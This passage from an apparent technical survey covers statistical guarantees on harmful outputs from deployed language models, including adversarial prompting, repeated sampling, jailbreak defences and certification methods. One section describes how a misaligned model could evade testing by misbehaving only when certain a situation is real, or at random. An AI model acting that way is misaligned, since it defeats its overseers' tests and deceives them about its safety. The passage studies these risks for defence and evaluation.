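The model's answer to each prompt has a risk score from 0 to 1. Before the score is available, the system sets a threshold that it predicts the score will not exceed. An error occurs when the score exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is above a cutoff, such as 0.5, the operator withholds the answer or asks a person to review it.

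The threshold is a high percentile of earlier scores, and the rule adjusts which percentile to use. Let α be the target error rate and aₜ the working level at step t, which starts at α. The threshold is then roughly the value that a share 1 − aₜ of past scores stay below. With eₜ equal to 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and a step size s, the update is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + s(α − eₜ)

With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.02, an error lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the threshold and makes the system more cautious. Each answer without an error raises the level by 0.002, so nine of them offset one error.

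Adding up the updates over T answers gives

average error rate − α = (a₁ − a_{T+1}) / (Ts)

The level cannot wander far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the rule sets an infinite threshold, so no error is possible. Above 1, it sets the threshold so low that an error is certain. It follows that

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + s) / (Ts)

After 10,000 answers in the example, the error rate must be within 0.46 percentage points of 10%. The proof makes no assumption about the prompts, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them. If the operator shows an answer only when the threshold is at most 0.5, every shown answer with a score above 0.5 is also an error, so the share of such answers cannot exceed the error rate.

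The rule needs a score for every answer, including those the operator withholds. If an automatic judge could supply reliable scores at once, the operator could just block the harmful answers. The rule is more useful when scores arrive later, for example from human reviewers. User complaints would be a poor substitute, because the rule would count every unreported harm as a correct forecast and lower its threshold.

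A long-run average is also weak protection against a single grave harm. The rule reacts only after an error, and it makes the same adjustment whether a score of 0.03 exceeded a threshold of 0.02 or the model gave out instructions for a weapon. A stricter target doesn't solve this, because with a step size of 0.02, the formula guarantees an error rate within one in a million of its target only after 51 million scored answers. The guarantee also prevents the error rate from staying below the target, so if no errors occur for long enough, the rule becomes less cautious until some do.

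Errors can also cluster within the average. Over any stretch of K answers, the error rate equals the target plus the fall in the level divided by K × s. In the example, a fall of 0.24 over 120 answers means an error rate of 20%, twice the target.

Opoku and Banahene compared online rules with a fixed threshold, with a target error rate of 10% in the main tests. On artificial data with abrupt changes, the fixed threshold was wrong two thirds of the time, while all the methods that used the online update came within 2 percentage points of the target. They also had GPT-2 continue 4,000 sentence openings, sorted into four bands by toxicity. In the first 150 answers after each change of band, the fixed threshold was wrong 14.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a simple online rule that used only recent answers.

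A rule can meet its target and still be useless because it withholds almost every answer. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered exam questions from many subjects, every method came close to the 10% target, but the thresholds were so high that the operator would have withheld at least 99.9% of the answers.

Opoku and Banahene's own rule also gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. The idea has a theoretical basis. If the working level stays fixed and the scores are independent given the prompts, the chance of an error on the current prompt is at most

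α + 2 Σ wᵢ · TV(Lᵢ, L)

where wᵢ is the weight of past prompt i, Lᵢ is the distribution of its risk scores and L is the distribution for the current prompt. If the average distance is 0.05, a 10% target allows an error rate of up to 20%. Similar prompts should have similar score distributions, and so a smaller penalty, but nobody can compute the penalty from one answer per prompt. Using fewer past prompts also makes the threshold less precise.

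In practice the weights barely helped. At equally strict thresholds, they changed the error rate after a shift by at most 0.55 percentage points on average in every setting, compared with the simpler online rule. A prompt's unfamiliarity did not reliably predict errors either. The tenth of prompts least like earlier ones had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the rest on the exam questions, but 4.4 points lower on the GPT-2 task. The models were small, and the targets, from 5% to 30%, are far above any tolerable rate of serious harm.

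### When the release changes the traffic

A better model attracts new uses, so releasing it can shift users' prompts away from the distribution on which its developer tested it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of predictions that influence what they predict. For instance, a forecast of light traffic on a road can draw enough drivers there to make the forecast wrong. The theory describes such effects with a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that its release would produce.

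Write D_old for the prompts that users send to the current model, D_new for those they would send to its replacement, and R_new for the replacement's average risk. Then

R_new(D_new) = R_new(D_old) + [R_new(D_new) − R_new(D_old)]

Replaying old conversations, as in the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues, estimates the first term on the right. The bracketed term is the effect of the release, which can't be measured with data from before the release.

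That effect can reverse the conclusion of a test. Suppose a new model halves the mixed service's risk on sensitive prompts, from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. On the old traffic, the average risk falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁸. But if users find the new model more helpful on sensitive matters and therefore raise the share of such prompts from 0.1% to 0.3% of traffic, the average risk is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, higher than before the upgrade.

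There is some direct evidence that a new model changes how people write. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compares 246 users' last sessions with GPT-3.5 to their first sessions with GPT-4 and finds that the variety of their phrasing differed significantly. These users had chosen to try the new model, and the comparison measures wording rather than risk, so it doesn't show how large the bracket would be for any harm.

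Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or doing well on current data, from steering, or moving people toward data on which the model does well. Steering could lower a chatbot's harm rate if the model refused so many health questions that worried users went elsewhere. The service would look safer, but those users might get worse advice from another source.

If a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the data that its last release produced, then under certain conditions the process settles at a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it generates. One condition is that the data change only slightly when the model changes. Another is that the loss function is strongly convex, which is generally not true for large neural networks. Even a stable model may have a higher risk on the traffic it attracts than another model would have on its own traffic.

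A staged release can limit the danger. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a setting so cautious that it causes no loss, such as a filter that blocks everything. The operator gathers data at the current setting λ and moves to a less cautious setting λ′ only if

loss at λ′ on the current data + sampling margin + τ(λ − λ′) ≤ limit

The last term on the left allows for how people will react to the change. The operator repeats the step until further progress is negligible. If τ is larger than the data's true sensitivity to the setting, every stage stays within the limit at the chosen confidence level.

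Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field. They tested the procedure on predictions of loan defaults. It would be hard to apply to rare harms from a chatbot, because the sampling margin alone would require tens of millions of clean answers at each stage. The procedure also assumes that people's reaction depends only on the current setting, but users may take months to discover what a new model can do.

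### When the system changes

The formulas for a changed mix of prompts assume that each prompt's risk, p(x), stays the same. A similar formula covers a changed model. If the new version makes no answer more than κ times as probable as before, each prompt's risk rises by a factor of at most κ. But κ can be large even when the probability of each token changes little, because the changes multiply over the answer. If every token can become 1% more probable than before, an answer of 500 tokens can become 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as probable.

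*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists several parts of a service that can change besides the model's weights: standing instructions, safety classifiers, search functions, tools and the routing of requests between models. If a filter that stops 99% of harmful answers fails, the service becomes 100 times as risky, even with the same users and model.

The formulas fail for another reason when the standing instructions change. These instructions are part of every prompt, so adding one sentence to them replaces every old prompt with a new one. The total variation distance between the old and new prompt distributions is then 1 and no finite Γ exists, even if the added sentence doesn't affect the answers. The operator has to test again or find another argument that the old and new risks are similar.

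A cheap check is to send the same requests to the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes:

Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The measure identifies requests that someone should inspect, but it misses a change from a harmless answer to a harmful one, because both count as answers. It is also too coarse for rare harms. If none of 3,000 randomly drawn requests changes its outcome, up to 0.1% of all requests may still have changed, which is as large as the mixed service's entire share of sensitive prompts. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that testing a model's visible answers cannot reliably show whether it will remain aligned after an update.

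Outsiders often do not know when a developer changes its system. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports an audit of public documentation from 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosting companies). To pass, a provider had to identify the version it had evaluated, let users see which version was answering them, and explain which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. None met all three requirements.

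The audit also included small tests of running services. Behavior varied with the language of the request, between different access points for the model DeepSeek V3, and over 30 days even with settings meant to remove randomness. The tests could not identify the causes. Some variation over time may come from rounding on graphics processors, so such variation doesn't prove that a provider updated anything.

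Abraham and Bucknall found the same gap at nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to match an answer from the service to the evaluation of the version that produced it. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had evaluated, and some of its reported results came from other internal versions. Two of the nine marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

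A model's name does not reliably identify its version. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. The hosting company Replicate instead identifies each version by a code computed from its content, so a tester can check later that the same version is still running. Without such a code, outsiders could repeat their tests to look for changes, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way.

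Even when documentation is missing, a served model may behave the same as the tested one. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, checked for changes in behavior directly by repeating a bias test after a year. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

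The replacements for the missing models also favored elite universities, but by different amounts, so only the qualitative finding still held after a year. A risk bound is a claim about size, so it is the kind of result that goes out of date. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, but New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

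Future models may change even without a new release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes systems that keep learning while they serve users. In such a system, p(x) can change between conversations, and a week-long test measures a mixture of versions, possibly none of which is still running when the test ends.

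## Prompts chosen to cause harm

The average risk weights each prompt by its share of the traffic. A hostile user ignores those shares and looks for the prompt with the highest risk. Since no single prompt can contribute more than the whole sum, every prompt x satisfies

D(x) · p(x) ≤ R(D), and therefore p(x) ≤ R(D)/D(x)

The mixed service has an average risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A prompt that makes up a thousandth of its traffic can therefore have a risk of at most about one in 9,000. For a prompt rarer than one in nine million, this upper limit is above 1, so the average doesn't restrict how risky the prompt can be. Almost any prompt an attacker writes is rarer than that.

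Wu and Hilton trace the problem to training. Developers optimize a model to do well on average, but the model can still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs. An attacker then makes those inputs common.

### Random users, attack lists and shared attacks

A random user who sends 10,000 queries to the mixed service has about a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful output. The average risk describes this user well.

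A fixed list of attacks is a prompt distribution, so a developer can bound the average risk on it by testing a random sample. An attack outside the list can still succeed every time. BEAVER's results for adversarial instructions likewise apply only to the set its developers wrote. Developers often respond with adversarial training, in which they search for prompts that cause harm and train the model on them, but Wu and Hilton point out that a model trained against one search method generally gains little protection against others. A failed search is also poor evidence of safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest outputs, a search over inputs often finds no trigger, and the estimated probability falls to zero.

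An adaptive user chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. A softer refusal or a half-useful reply shows which change of wording helped. If such a user needs 1,000 queries to find a wording with a risk of 1%, another 69 attempts with it give an even chance of success, compared with about 6,900 attempts for a prompt with a risk of 10⁻⁴.

If the user publishes the wording, other people can use it without having to search for it themselves. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) notes that some adversarial text works when added before or after many different requests, which makes it especially easy to share. If a thousand people each made 69 attempts with the 1% wording, they would get about 690 harmful outputs in total. People can also share the outputs, so a single success may be enough when the output contains dangerous instructions.

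### Trying the same prompt again

Even without a better wording, a persistent user can repeat a prompt in one fresh chat after another. For a sensitive prompt on the mixed service, the chance of at least one harmful output in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

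A program that sends one query a second makes 10,000 attempts in less than three hours. If the operator blocks an account after ten refused requests, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.1% per account, but someone with 1,000 accounts again has a 63% chance.

The number of attempts is also a natural measure of how well a model resists a given prompt. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define the time-to-unsafe-sampling T as the number of answers up to and including the first harmful one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the first t answers are all harmless is

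P(T > t) = (1 − p(x))ᵗ

and the average of T is 1/p(x). For a risk of 10⁻⁴ the average is 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that harm comes within the first 1,054 attempts. A cautious usage limit would therefore be near 1,000.

Usually nobody knows p(x), and harm may be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. Davidov and colleagues treat this as a problem in survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event, such as a patient's death. If a patient is still alive when a trial ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, after 500 harmless answers, we know only that T is above 500.

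The method starts by training a program to predict T from the text of a prompt. The researchers then check the predictions on separate prompts. To save computation, they select some of these prompts at random and sample each one up to a predicted number of attempts, or until harm occurs. The selected prompts get extra weight to make up for those left out. If harm comes too early too often, the researchers lower the predictions. The result is a lower bound L(x) for each prompt such that

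P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α

apart from a margin that shrinks as the number of checking prompts grows. Here X is a random new prompt and α is the allowed share of errors, for example 10%. A lower bound on the number of attempts works like an upper bound on risk, so it can support a claim of safety.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 99,000 half-sentences, which the small model Llama 3.2 1B had to complete without toxic language. With a target of 90%, the bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget, but they were always below 2,400 attempts. A prompt whose true 90% bound is 2,400 attempts has a risk of about 4 in 100,000 per attempt, so the experiment provides little evidence about rarer harms.

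The guarantee also holds when attempts depend on one another, as when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal. But it assumes that new prompts and sequences of attempts come from the same distribution as those used for checking, and it holds only on average over prompts. The 90% guarantee can still hold if the method assigns every prompt a bound of 1,000 attempts and 5% of prompts produce harm on the first attempt. An attacker will look for prompts in that 5%. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail for a group of prompts selected because their bounds are especially high or low.

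### What a uniform bound would settle

A uniform bound limits the risk of every possible prompt, including those that nobody has thought of. If p(x) ≤ ε for every x, then for any n queries

P(at least one harmful output) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

The bound ε applies to every prompt, so the next prompt has at most an ε chance of producing harm, whatever the user has learned from earlier answers. Adding these bounds over n queries gives nε. The proof covers adaptive users and groups who share attacks. It also covers long conversations, because the earlier turns are part of the prompt.

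A uniform bound holds for any mix of prompts, including new kinds of prompt. If the bound ε is one in a million, a user with 10,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success. The mixed service would need a much smaller ε, about 3 in a trillion, to keep its chance of any harmful output in a year below 1%. Such a bound would still depend on the judge, and it would no longer be guaranteed after the operator changed the system.

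Sampling prompts cannot establish a uniform bound, which requires that no prompt's risk be above ε. It can only limit the share of prompts above ε, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Under greedy decoding, each prompt's risk is either 0 or 1, apart from rounding effects, so any uniform bound below 1 would mean that no harmful prompt exists. A uniform bound therefore has to come from the way the system works.

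### Certifying a narrow domain

Emde and colleagues build such a bound for a service with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions. They want to limit the chance that any prompt, however hostile, makes the service produce text outside its domain. F is the set of forbidden answers, such as advice on tax fraud, and can leave out harmless off-topic nonsense.

Their atomic certificate concerns one exact answer y. It states that for every prompt x, the system gives y with probability at most ε_y. A domain certificate with value ε states that this probability is at most ε for every answer in F:

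M(y|x) ≤ ε for all prompts x and all answers y in F

Here M(y|x) is the probability that the whole system returns y in response to x.

To obtain the certificates, they add a guide model G to the main model L. The guide is a small language model trained only on text from the domain, and it never sees the user's prompt. Their procedure, called VALID, has these steps:

1. The main model proposes an answer y with N tokens.
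2. The system computes L(y|x)/G(y), which is how many times as probable the answer is under the main model as under the guide.
3. If the ratio is at most 2^(kN), the user gets the answer. The operator chooses k, which sets how much the two models may differ per token.
4. Otherwise the main model proposes another answer, up to T times in total. If the system rejects them all, it declines to answer.

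This gives a bound that does not contain the prompt:

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The system can return y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). Each round then proposes y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and there are at most T rounds, so the probability of returning y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). If an attacker makes the main model almost certain to give an off-topic response, L(y|x) exceeds the limit and the system rejects the response. The proof makes no assumption about how the main model behaves, so it would hold even for an adversarial model.

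In an example from Emde and colleagues, the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in a medical answer and 0.01 in an off-topic answer, so the main model's probability per token is 2 times the guide's for the medical answer and 10 times for the off-topic one. With k = 2, the system allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the medical answer and rejects the other. If T is 1 and the off-topic answer is 50 tokens long, no prompt can make the system produce that exact answer with a probability above 0.04⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰.

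Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of texts from the domain, 95% of the off-topic texts had a certified probability below 10⁻¹⁰. For medical questions, a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic answer in their test set made the system reject 15% of the good answers. On a benchmark of medical research questions, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

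However, these limits apply to each answer separately, while an operator cares about the chance of getting any forbidden answer. Suppose a model always explains how to commit tax fraud, but at 20 places in the explanation it chooses among ten equally likely words. There are then 10²⁰ versions, each with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the model satisfies an extremely strict domain certificate even though it gives a forbidden answer every time.

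Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing the bounds over all of F is intractable, and they use the worst answer in a finite data set instead. They suggest that an operator who receives 10 requests a second and can tolerate one response from such a set per year should aim for an ε of about 10⁻⁹. At that ε, any one response would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, which is within the operator's tolerance. But if the set contains 10,000 responses, the same certificate allows up to about 3,150 responses from the set a year.

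The sum does have a simple form. For forbidden answers of N tokens, adding up the bounds gives

P(forbidden answer of N tokens) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F_N)

where G(F_N) is the guide's total probability of producing any such answer by itself. This total is the same for every prompt, so in principle an operator could estimate it once. The difficulty is the multiplier. With k = 2 and 50 tokens it is about 10³⁰, so a bound of one in a million would require the guide's total to be below 10⁻³⁶. In the medical tests, the value of k that best separated on-topic from off-topic answers was 5.35, which makes the multiplier about 10⁸⁰. Nobody could confirm such small totals by sampling from the guide. For answers of five tokens and k = 2, the multiplier is only about 1,000, so a useful bound on all forbidden answers is more plausible for a system that gives very short replies.

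VALID also has a gap for harmful answers inside the domain. The guide may be unable to tell a correct statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so VALID cannot reliably catch a wrong drug dose. The guide also judges answers without their questions. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower.

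### Disrupting the attack

SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, relies on the fragility of some attacks. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a few random characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. The original certificate assumed that an attack string added to the end of a request always fails if at least k of its characters are changed.

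Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. In their tests, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not drop abruptly to zero. They therefore assume only that an attack string still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The probability a that one altered copy defeats the attack then satisfies

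a ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes fall within the attack string)

and the binomial distribution gives the chance that at least half of the copies do so.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case uses Llama 2 and an attack that optimizes the added string automatically. After k characters of that string were changed, the measured success rate was about 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which is below 5% from k = 6 onward. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defense changes 24. At least six changes then fall within the attack string 97.8% of the time, so a, the probability that one altered copy stops the attack, is at least 0.93. They say that ten copies are typically enough to stop 95% of attacks, but by their formula three copies would stop 98.6% and ten would stop 99.998%.

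Those high figures require ε to be at most 5% for the attacker's particular string, but the fitted curve averages over many strings. Suppose 5% of attack strings still work after any change and the rest always fail after six changes. The average success rate after six changes is still 5%, but more copies do not help against the robust strings, and an attacker who finds one can reuse and share it.

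The certificate also assumes that the attacker cannot see the random changes or adjust the string to them during a single call. The value of ε comes from known attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters each. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that it may not carry over to other attacks and models, and that attacks which exploit the structure of language may not fit the assumptions. Someone who knows about the defense could also look for strings that still work when characters are changed. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a defense independently stops each attempt with probability 95%, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

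### Hostile traffic times success rate

Without a uniform bound, an operator can estimate the average risk by splitting the traffic. If h is the share of hostile queries, s their success rate and r the average risk of all other queries, then

R = h · s + (1 − h) · r

On the mixed service, 1,000 hostile queries a day with a success rate of 1% would add ten harmful outputs a day. The formula is correct for any past period, but it fails as a forecast if the operator measures h and s separately and treats them as fixed.

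Suppose that on nine days out of ten there are 1,000 hostile queries with a success rate of 1%. On the tenth day someone publishes a new attack, and there are 5,000 hostile queries with a success rate of 20%. The service produces an average of 109 harmful outputs a day. But the daily averages are 1,400 hostile queries and a success rate of 2.9%, and their product is only 41. The error is the covariance of the two factors:

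E[h · s] = E[h] · E[s] + Cov(h, s)

Weighting the success rate by the number of hostile queries would give the right total for those ten days, but nobody knows next month's weights. The factors also change with the defense. If a new filter cuts the success rate to a tenth, some attackers will give up while others may try ten times as often.

Terrorism analysts met this problem when they calculated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) argued that this formula can misdirect spending on defenses. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that the three factors depend on one another because an intelligent adversary exploits opportunities where vulnerability and consequences are high. It concluded that the three factors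 are suitable for thinking about the risk, but that multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) replaces the fixed success rate with the effort an attack requires. The developer estimates how long novices would need to cause a given harm with an unprotected model, and how many of them would be willing to spend that long. The developer then tests how long attackers need to get past the safeguards, adds this time to the estimate, and recalculates how many people would persist. This method accounts for attackers who give up, but it needs separate evidence of how much time people are willing to spend. A published attack can also cut the required time for everyone at once.

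### When the model does the selecting

A model can also select the inputs on which it causes harm. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might behave well on every input that could be a test and cause harm only on inputs that no test could contain. It would then pass every sampled test, however large.

*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* explains why such a model would not need to recognize tests. It can pass every test by misbehaving only when it is certain that a situation is real, even if it is certain in only 1% of high-stakes situations. It could become certain by, for instance, writing a message to a public blockchain and checking that it appears there, which would be very expensive to fake. A model that instead misbehaves whenever it does not detect a test will fail the first test it does not recognize. Test recognition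 rates, such as those OpenAI has published, therefore do not measure the relevant ability, which is recognizing with certainty that a situation is real.

The post also describes a strategy that doesn't require the model to recognize whether a situation is real. A model that misbehaves at random once in 10,000 interactions has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. On the mixed service, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. Ordinary statistics can deal with this strategy, because 1,000 clean tests support only the claim that the rate is below 0.3%, which is true of this model. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. More tests do not help against a model that waits for unmistakably real situations, because those situations have zero probability in the test distribution.

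It is unclear how a model would carry out either strategy. Monitors might notice if it reasoned about the plan in writing, and each way around this is individually unlikely, according to the post. The post also reports that when Claude, GPT and Gemini were asked in May 2026 how they would act if misaligned, all three mentioned the need to be careful around unrecognized tests. Their answers show that the models can describe the idea, but are no evidence that any of them follows it. One commenter warns that a model could also react to something more specific than real use, such as signs that it is running at a particular laboratory. Evidence that models cannot tell tests from deployment in general would then give false confidence.

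*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that there is a limit to how realistic tests can be. Testers must restrict the harm an untrusted model can do during a test, but a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to cause harm. A capable model could use this difference to tell a test from a deployment. Developers cannot directly measure how well it does so, because they would have to deploy the model to see how it behaves in deployment.

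A follow-up post, *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, proposes putting trusted human experts in the model's place. The experts work in some environments that resemble the tests and others that give them real power, including access to the internet and a computing cluster, and they try to work out which kind they are in. If they cannot, this is some evidence that a model of roughly expert ability could not either.

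Models may be better than people at picking up faint clues in text. The proposal therefore also includes training a classifier, built on the model itself, to sort records of the experts' work into the two kinds. The main gap is that these records cover only what the human experts chose to explore, while a model might also use its skill to decide where to look for clues. The experiments would also be expensive and, according to the post, probably would not work for models far above human ability.

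Readers of the two posts suggested methods that need fewer resources. One is to build increasingly realistic tests and see when the model stops recognizing them as tests, although a scheming model could pretend not to notice. Another is to start from real tasks given to an earlier model and simulate the tools' responses, much as OpenAI does for its coding agent, although this again misses any new uses.

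A model that needs only one opportunity can wait for the most convincingly real situation in, say, a billion deployments. One commenter further objects that far fewer tests cannot limit how convincing that situation will be. Even if experts failed to recognize any of 3,000 randomly drawn real situations as real, up to 0.1% of all real situations could still be recognizable, or a million in a billion.

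## Whether open-ended deployment has a risk to be bounded

A bound on average risk holds for a stated distribution of prompts. A skeptic can object that an open chatbot has no such distribution, so a sentence like "this chatbot answers harmfully less than once in a million times" is neither true nor false. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee about a whole service needs a probability distribution over prompts.
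2. Open-ended use has no fixed distribution, because users, tools and the release itself keep changing it.
3. Even at one moment, the answer depends on whose use one counts.
4. So an unqualified guarantee, which names no distribution, period or users, has no definite content.

The conclusion is right about unqualified guarantees, but each premise has exceptions, which show how to write a qualified guarantee that is still meaningful.

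### The case for the premises

Average risk, R(D) = Σ D(x) · p(x), can't be calculated without specifying the prompt distribution D. Kaur (2026) makes the same point about tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model is harmful only on prompts that are very rare in the test and very common in use, a clean test limits the risk on the test's prompts but not the risk in use, unless some assumption links the two distributions. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries. The test prompts had a similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. This difference is unsurprising because the test sets are made up of harmful requests, and Kaur notes that it doesn't show how far they are from real attacks.

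In support of the second premise, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, contrasts general-purpose AI with earlier narrow systems. A narrow system had a limited range of inputs and a fixed criterion of success, so a finding about it in one place was informative about another. General-purpose AI lacks that stability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the range of situations to consider stays wide even if it is limited to those in which a model might be deployed and cause harm, because neither condition excludes much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the diversity of uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. These arguments support the second premise less than they seem to, because they show that the risk is hard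 to measure, and a quantity can be hard to measure without being undefined.

The third premise is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with life insurance. To estimate the chance that Alice will die within a year, an insurer looks at how many similar people died. No one else matches Alice in every respect. Broader groups, formed by age, weight or illness, give different death rates, and the data don't determine which group is right. A chatbot user can similarly be grouped with nurses, Spanish speakers or people who write at night, and each group may have a different risk.

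Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of this problem, although people often associate it only with defining probability as a frequency. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as the basic ones. On that view, "Alice's risk" is incomplete until one specifies conditions, such as her age and illness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly treats a model's test failure rate in each category, such as self-harm or hate, as a conditional probability, which one can then combine with how common the category is in use.

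### Undefined, or only unknown

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states the argument mathematically. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI competent across the whole range of intellectual tasks, but the reasoning also applies to risk. Majumdar defines competence relative to a distribution of tasks, so an agent that does well on some tasks and badly on others can count as general under one distribution but not another. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that names no distribution is undefined, which is a stronger criticism than calling it false.

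The proof holds only if performance differs from task to task. The even service, whose prompts are all equally risky, has a definite average risk even if nobody knows the mix of prompts. The more a service's risk varies between prompts, the more the missing distribution matters.

Majumdar also states that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy the property, but the proof shows something weaker. It replaces a share η of the tasks with one that the agent fails. If the standard tolerates failure on a share δ of tasks, this change is certain to break it only if η is larger than δ. An agent that never fails now, and is allowed to fail on 5% of tasks, still meets the standard after any change of up to 5%. For rare harms, however, the tolerated share is tiny. If an operator promises that at most one query in a million will be a prompt that reliably produces harm, two such queries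 in a million break the promise. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to claims of general competence but a serious one to claims about rare harms.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on software engineering to reach the related conclusion that a program's reliability depends on how often its users trigger its faults, so a count of faults is a poor measure of it. One user may often enter inputs that trigger a fault, while another user of the same program almost never does. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

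Zhao sees this dependence as a reason to specify the users, the failure and the service version. Once an assessor has done that, the failure rate is an ordinary quantity, and evidence can support or refute claims about it.

### Three cases

Suppose a nurse and a novelist both use the mixed service, and each sends 40 queries a day on 200 days a year. Half of the nurse's queries are sensitive questions about drug doses, each with a risk of 10⁻⁴. One in a thousand of the novelist's queries is sensitive.

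| | Average risk | Chance of at least one harmful answer in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 33% |
| Novelist | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09% |

The service's average risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is accurate for the novelist but about 450 times too low for the nurse. The answer does depend on whose use one counts, but it is definite once the claim specifies the users, because the nurse, the novelist and the service each have a definite risk.

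Who the users are can also affect what counts as harm. Suppose a nurse and a novelist both ask for the highest safe dose of a drug and receive the same wrong number. The nurse might give that dose to a patient, while the novelist might put it in a book. A judge that sees only the text has to give both answers the same label. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticizes most safety evaluations for testing isolated prompts without considering who is using the system. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compared scores for the same real conversations with and without the user's health profile. Scores were lower with the profile, and the judge rated harm as more likely, more serious and less well guarded against. The judge's instructions also differed slightly, which may explain part of the effect.

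In the second case, the operator connects the model to a hospital's patient records a month after release. If 1% of queries use the new tool and each has a one-in-a-thousand risk of producing a harmful output, the service goes from about one harmful output a day to about 100. If a bound published at release for "the chatbot" covered only the original system, it may still be correct, but it no longer applies to the service people use. If it also covered any later tool, the original test provided no evidence for that part. This case supports the second premise well, and the remedy is to specify in the claim which changes it allows.

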